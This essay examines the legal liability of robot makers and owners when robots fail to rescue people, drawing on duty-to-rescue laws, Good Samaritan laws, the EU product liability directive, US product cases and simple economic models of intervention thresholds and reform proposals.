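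The maker of a rescue robot could hardly claim the same ignorance as the officers. If a machine with flashing lights and "Guardian" in its name runs toward a pond, the people on the bank will probably leave the rescue to it. If it then stops at the edge because it isn't waterproof, they have lost several seconds. The company should have foreseen this delay, so it may owe the child a duty even though its robot never touched her.

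### Countries that punish doing nothing

Many European countries make it a crime not to carry out an easy rescue. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code punishes failing to help in an accident or emergency with up to a year in prison or a fine. It applies only when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of the person, particularly when they can help without considerable danger to themselves or breaching another important duty. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code is harsher, with up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. People can meet the French duty by helping in person or by getting others to come.

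Linden counts five American states with a general duty to help: Vermont, Rhode Island, Hawaii, Wisconsin and Minnesota. The penalties are small, and the maximum fine in Vermont is $100. Vermont passed its law after doctors asked for protection from lawsuits if they stopped at accidents. The legislature agreed, but it also imposed a duty to help on everyone in the state.

A robot cannot commit any of these crimes, and neither can an owner who doesn't know that anyone is in danger. But suppose a milk robot in Munich that can swim sends its owner live pictures of a drowning child and requests permission to go in. The owner now knows about the emergency. Sending the robot wouldn't endanger him, so he couldn't plead danger to himself, as a passer-by on the bank could. He would have to argue that it was unreasonable to expect him to risk an expensive machine, which is a poor argument when a child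 is drowning.

If a child is drowning and the robot can't swim, a person who knows about the danger should phone for help. Quebec's charter of rights, which imposes a duty to rescue similar to those in Germany and France, specifically mentions calling for aid. German and French courts would presumably also consider a call sufficient if the person had no better option. These duties don't require the maker to build a robot that swims, because the maker doesn't know about the child.

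In common-law countries without such a statute, the owner could usually watch the pictures and legally do nothing. A hotel or a school could not, because it already has a duty to take reasonable care of its guests or pupils. If a school had a poolside robot that could pull children out of the water, and a teacher left it switched off to save the battery, a court could easily find this careless.

Whether a school must buy such a robot is a separate question. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, the owners of two tugboats were liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. But radios were cheap and reliable, unlike rescue robots.

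### Good Samaritan laws

Before Good Samaritan laws, a passer-by who did nothing was safe from lawsuits, while one who tried to help and was careless might have to pay damages. Almost all American states and Canadian provinces have since passed such laws to correct this. The laws protect rescuers fully or partly from liability, generally unless they were grossly negligent, meaning much more careless than someone who makes an ordinary mistake.

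Good Samaritan laws would probably not protect a robot's maker. They typically cover people who come across an emergency and help without expecting payment. The maker isn't at the scene, and it sold the robot for money. It also had years to consider what the robot should do, so it deserves less forgiveness than a stranger who has seconds to decide. Most of these laws probably don't cover a paid remote operator either. An owner who happens to be nearby and tells his robot to pull a child out of a pond has the best claim to protection, because he is a volunteer using a tool, as he would be if he threw the child a rope.

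A legislature could extend the immunity to makers, but it shouldn't copy the rule for passers-by, which excuses everything short of gross negligence. That rule would protect a company that had tested its robot reasonably well on adults but not quite enough on children. The company could have prevented injuries by testing more, whereas the rule is meant to excuse mistakes that nobody had time to prevent.

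### Products meant to prevent damage

In Europe, product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, so people injured by a defective robot do not have to prove that its maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

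Courts must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is defective. Under Article 7(2)(i), these include any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose, which bears directly on robots that do nothing. For example, a smoke alarm's failure to sound counts toward a finding that it is defective, even though the alarm didn't start the fire.

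The clause would apply to a robot sold to catch people when they fall, but hardly to one made to fetch milk. Humanoids that do housework and also "keep an eye on Grandma" fall between the two, and a maker could argue that protection is only one of their purposes. That argument might not help much, because courts must also consider how the company presented the product and what use it could reasonably foresee.

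Missing one fall would not automatically make a robot defective, because people can't reasonably expect it to catch somebody who trips in another room. The claimant still has to prove a defect and show that it caused the injury, though the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose its evidence, such as the robot's recordings, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

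Article 13 could be expensive for makers of protective robots. If a careless driver hits a child at a school crossing because a defect kept the robot there from stepping in, the driver's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the child. The maker may have to pay in full and then try to recover some of the money from the driver. A European country cannot shield the maker with a Good Samaritan law, because Article 15 forbids national law to limit this liability toward the injured person.

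The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, following a correction in May that moved the date forward by a day. An individual robot sold before then stays under the old rules. A directive doesn't directly impose obligations on private companies, so it has to be put into national law. Member states have until 9 December to do this, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), had its first reading on 4 March. It was still going through parliament in June, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives 9 December as the planned start date for the new law.

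### Saws that cut fingers and cars that don't brake

American courts have more experience with claims that a product should have protected someone. In 2005, Carlos Osorio was cutting wood on a $179 Ryobi table saw when his hand slipped into the blade. He sued, arguing that the saw should have had a device like SawStop, which detects flesh and immediately stops and retracts the blade. Its inventor, Stephen Gass, had shown it to Ryobi in 2000.

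A jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and the First Circuit federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). Under Massachusetts law, juries weigh how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what it would cost, and what new problems it would cause. Gass testified that his device would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. That could have nearly doubled the price of Osorio's saw, but the jury was free to decide that the device was worth the added cost.

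Gass conceded that SawStop could also trigger when nobody was touching the blade, particularly in wet or pressure-treated wood. A false trigger stops the work but doesn't hurt anyone. A defendant couldn't tell a jury the same about a robot that grabs people by mistake.

The Arizona Supreme Court reached a different result in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022). In 2015 a Jeep without automatic emergency braking, which was optional on that model, ran into the back of Melissa Varela's stationary car, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. The manufacturer argued that federal policy on the technology ruled out lawsuits over its absence. The court rejected that argument and let the case continue, without deciding whether the Jeep was defective. Marquette Law School's *As We Approach our Autonomous Future*, written after a lower court had ruled the same way, answered "maybe so" to the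 question of whether courts might come to see conventional cars as defective.

In July 2026 the same court made that much less likely. The driver of a Toyota 4Runner had fallen asleep, crossed the centre line and hit Shawn and Tanya Maywald's car. They argued that the 4Runner should have had a system that warns drivers when they drift out of their lane. The court found no defect, according to JSH's *Maywald v. Toyota Motor Corp., No. CV-25-0009-PR* (2026), a law firm's summary, because ordinary drivers know that staying awake is their job and don't expect the car to prevent careless driving. A claimant has to show that the product is unsafe for its ordinary use, not just that an extra feature would have made it safer.

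Someone who sued because a milk robot didn't rescue them would probably lose in Arizona and might well lose in Massachusetts. Ryobi's saw cut Osorio's fingers and the 4Runner hit the Maywalds, so in both cases the missing safeguard would have limited a danger from the product itself. A milk robot passing a pond isn't part of the danger. The *Osorio* judgment also discusses an American ruling that the robot's maker could cite, about a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body than other models but was cooler and easier to move in. The court in that case held that a manufacturer doesn't have to sell only the safest possible version.

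Osorio also alleged that the big saw makers had all avoided SawStop because they understood that if one adopted it, the others would be easier to sue. The judgment reports this without deciding whether it was true. Robot makers could reason in the same way. Once one company shows that a household humanoid can reliably catch a falling person, its competitors' injured customers will be able to use that as evidence before a jury. This is less of a worry in Europe, because the directive says that the existence of a better product is not enough to make another one defective.

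### The threshold a maker would choose

The law usually makes companies pay when their robots hurt people, but seldom when a robot without a protective job fails to intervene. We can see how this affects the robot's design by putting invented prices on the push that moves an adult out of the way of a reversing lorry in 0.8 seconds. Being hit costs the victim $1 million (*H*), the push causes $100,000 of injury (*C*), and it averts 90% of the harm (*e*). As before, the robot should push when the probability *p* that the lorry will hit the person exceeds *C*/(*eH*), or about 11%.

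Now suppose that the maker cares only about its legal bill. It pays *C* for each false intervention. It pays nothing for the injuries in a genuine rescue, because the person is better off than if the robot had done nothing. For a missed intervention it pays an amount *M*. Pushing then costs the maker $(1-p)C$ on average and standing still costs it $pM$, so its robot pushes when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+M}$$

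If *M* is zero, the threshold is 100%, so the robot never pushes anyone, because it is never certain. At a 50% chance of a collision, a push would prevent $450,000 of harm on average and cause $100,000, but the maker would still program the robot to stand still because doing so saves the maker an expected $50,000.

Liability for missed interventions lowers the threshold:

| What the maker pays for a miss | The robot pushes when the chance of a collision exceeds |
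|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| $100,000 | 50% |
| $400,000 | 20% |
| $800,000 | 11% |
| $5 million | 2% |

The maker chooses the socially best threshold when *M* equals $eH-C$, the harm the push would have averted minus the injury it would have caused, or $800,000. An award of the full $1 million would make the robot intervene slightly too often, and a punitive award of $5 million would make it push people who were in very little danger.

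The threshold depends on the average amount that companies pay, including the cases in which nobody sues. Victims of a robot's inaction may be less likely to sue, because a man hit by a lorry may never learn that a robot across the yard had detected the danger, while a man pushed over by a robot knows which robot did it. If only one in eight of the people whom robots failed to help received their $800,000, the average would fall to $100,000 and the threshold would rise to 50%. But if victims of false interventions were equally unlikely to be paid, the threshold would return to 11%, because only the ratio of the two averages matters.

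The model leaves out customers, who may prefer a robot that rescues people, and engineers, who presumably don't want their robots to stand by while someone is hurt. It also assumes the maker knows *p*. But it fits the way companies build robots. In *Sophisticated Robots*, Hubbard (2014) observed that designers kept dangerous robots away from people, or had them stop when anyone came too close. He compared this to a crude version of Asimov's First Law and noted that it makes the robots much less useful. Liability is surely not the only reason for it, since a robot that can't tell people from objects ought to stop. The liability incentive will matter more once robots are good enough to help.

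### Why "guardian" is an expensive word

A company can largely choose whether it is liable when its robot fails to intervene, because that depends so much on how it describes the robot. In Europe, calling a robot a guardian invites a court to treat protection as its purpose, and in common-law countries it may amount to an undertaking. *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (Smith and Neznamov, 2019) lists misrepresentation and breach of contract among the grounds on which a company may have to pay even if it behaved reasonably. Advertisements for a robot that "protects your family" could lead to claims of both kinds.

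Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has sold 10,000 household robots, and each year 100 people near them get into serious danger of the sort above. The robots save 70 people, miss 30, and push 70 others for no reason. If the company calls the robots protective and pays $800,000 for each miss and $100,000 for each needless push, it pays $31 million a year, or $3,100 per robot. A competitor could sell the same machine as a "home assistant" that never touches anyone, and pay nothing.

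The protective robots are still much better for the public, preventing $49 million of harm a year even after subtracting the injuries they cause. Some customers would pay an extra $3,100 a year for that protection, but many would not, particularly if their health insurance already covered falls or if most of the people saved were strangers. The company would be tempted to keep the robot's abilities but drop the promise to rescue people, and to state in the manual that the robot is not a safety device. If the company promises nothing but the robot sometimes rescues people, they won't know whether to rely on it.

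Companies sell smoke alarms, airbags and lifejackets, so liability for failing to protect someone doesn't always keep protective products off the market. These products do one narrow job that a laboratory can test, and they mostly protect the people who buy them or live with them. A stair robot that only catches its owner might be insurable on the same terms, but a humanoid marketed as guarding everyone against everything probably isn't. Unitree sells its H2-X to "serve and guard" while advising onlookers to keep their distance, and a court may give more weight to the marketing than to the advice.

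### Changing the rules

Economists have mostly studied the harm that robots do. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose that a careless operator should pay for an accident, a careless victim should bear the loss, and the manufacturer should pay if neither was careless, even if the robot had no defect. They call this "manufacturer residual liability". It gives operators and victims a reason to take care, and manufacturers a reason to invest in safety research, which courts can't easily judge.

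In their model, *w* is how much operators use the robots, *z* is how active potential victims are, *p* is now the probability of an accident, *L* is the loss from one, and *r* is what the manufacturer spends on research and production. The expected loss is $wzpL/r$, so the total of loss and spending is lowest when

$$\frac{wzpL}{r^2}=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=\sqrt{wzpL}$$

If people use the robots four times as much and nothing else changes, the manufacturer should spend twice as much on safety. A manufacturer that has to pay for the remaining accidents will choose this amount on its own, since it bears the costs of both safety and accidents. But Guerra and colleagues point out that careful operators never pay, so they use their robots too much. They suggest that manufacturers charge by use, as a car insurer might charge by the mile.

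The proposal is sensible for robots that carry crates, but it would make the problem of missed interventions worse. It covers harm that a robot's decisions cause, and it makes the manufacturer pay for some blameless mistakes that the manufacturer can currently avoid paying for. The cheapest way to avoid these costs is to build a robot that never intervenes. The proposal also assumes that a human operator has some control, so it leaves out fully autonomous robots that would have to make rescues in under a second.

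A gentler proposal is a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet set requirements. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* suggests "quasi-safe harbors" such as a duty to monitor robots, built-in emergency brakes, and continuing support and patches. Companies that failed to meet these requirements would be liable, and those that met them would face only the ordinary rules. For a rescue robot, the list should also include tests for false interventions, like the tests for unnecessary braking in cars. The emergency brake would need careful design, because a robot that stops suddenly while supporting an old man may drop him.

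Companies may do only what is on any such list. The list also doesn't compensate people who are harmed when a robot fails to intervene. If the ordinary rules still make a company pay only for false interventions, the company will still be better off financially when its robot does nothing, even if the robot has passed every test.

Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Immunity for Personal Robotics* describes a case for protecting robot makers from some lawsuits. The immunity is named after the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The paper warns that early plaintiffs are likely to be sympathetic people, such as the elderly, and that a safety measure may prevent harm in one situation and help cause it in another. Both points apply to a robot that grabs people. But full immunity would set both *C* and *M* to zero, and a company that pays for neither kind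 of mistake has no financial reason to choose any particular threshold. Hubbard rejects both immunity and replacing lawsuits with no-fault insurance, because he thinks the existing system already balances safety and innovation fairly well. His argument is less convincing for robots that fail to catch people than for robots that bump into them.

Insurance could solve part of the problem without immunity. Suppose a fund paid 80% of every award, for both false and missed interventions, and the maker paid the rest. In the lorry example, the maker would pay $20,000 for a needless push and $160,000 for a miss, so its threshold would still be 11%. The company with 10,000 protective robots would pay $620 per robot instead of $3,100. Victims would still receive everything they were owed, so the scheme should be compatible with the European directive.

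But the maker would also gain only a fifth as much from improving its robots. A better detector that prevented $10 million of liability a year would save the company just $2 million, so it wouldn't spend $3 million a year to develop one. The fund could charge makers according to their records, but that would shift some of the costs back to them. If only makers of protective robots contribute to the fund, selling a robot as a "guardian" would still be expensive, so makers of household robots that could help but don't should probably contribute too.
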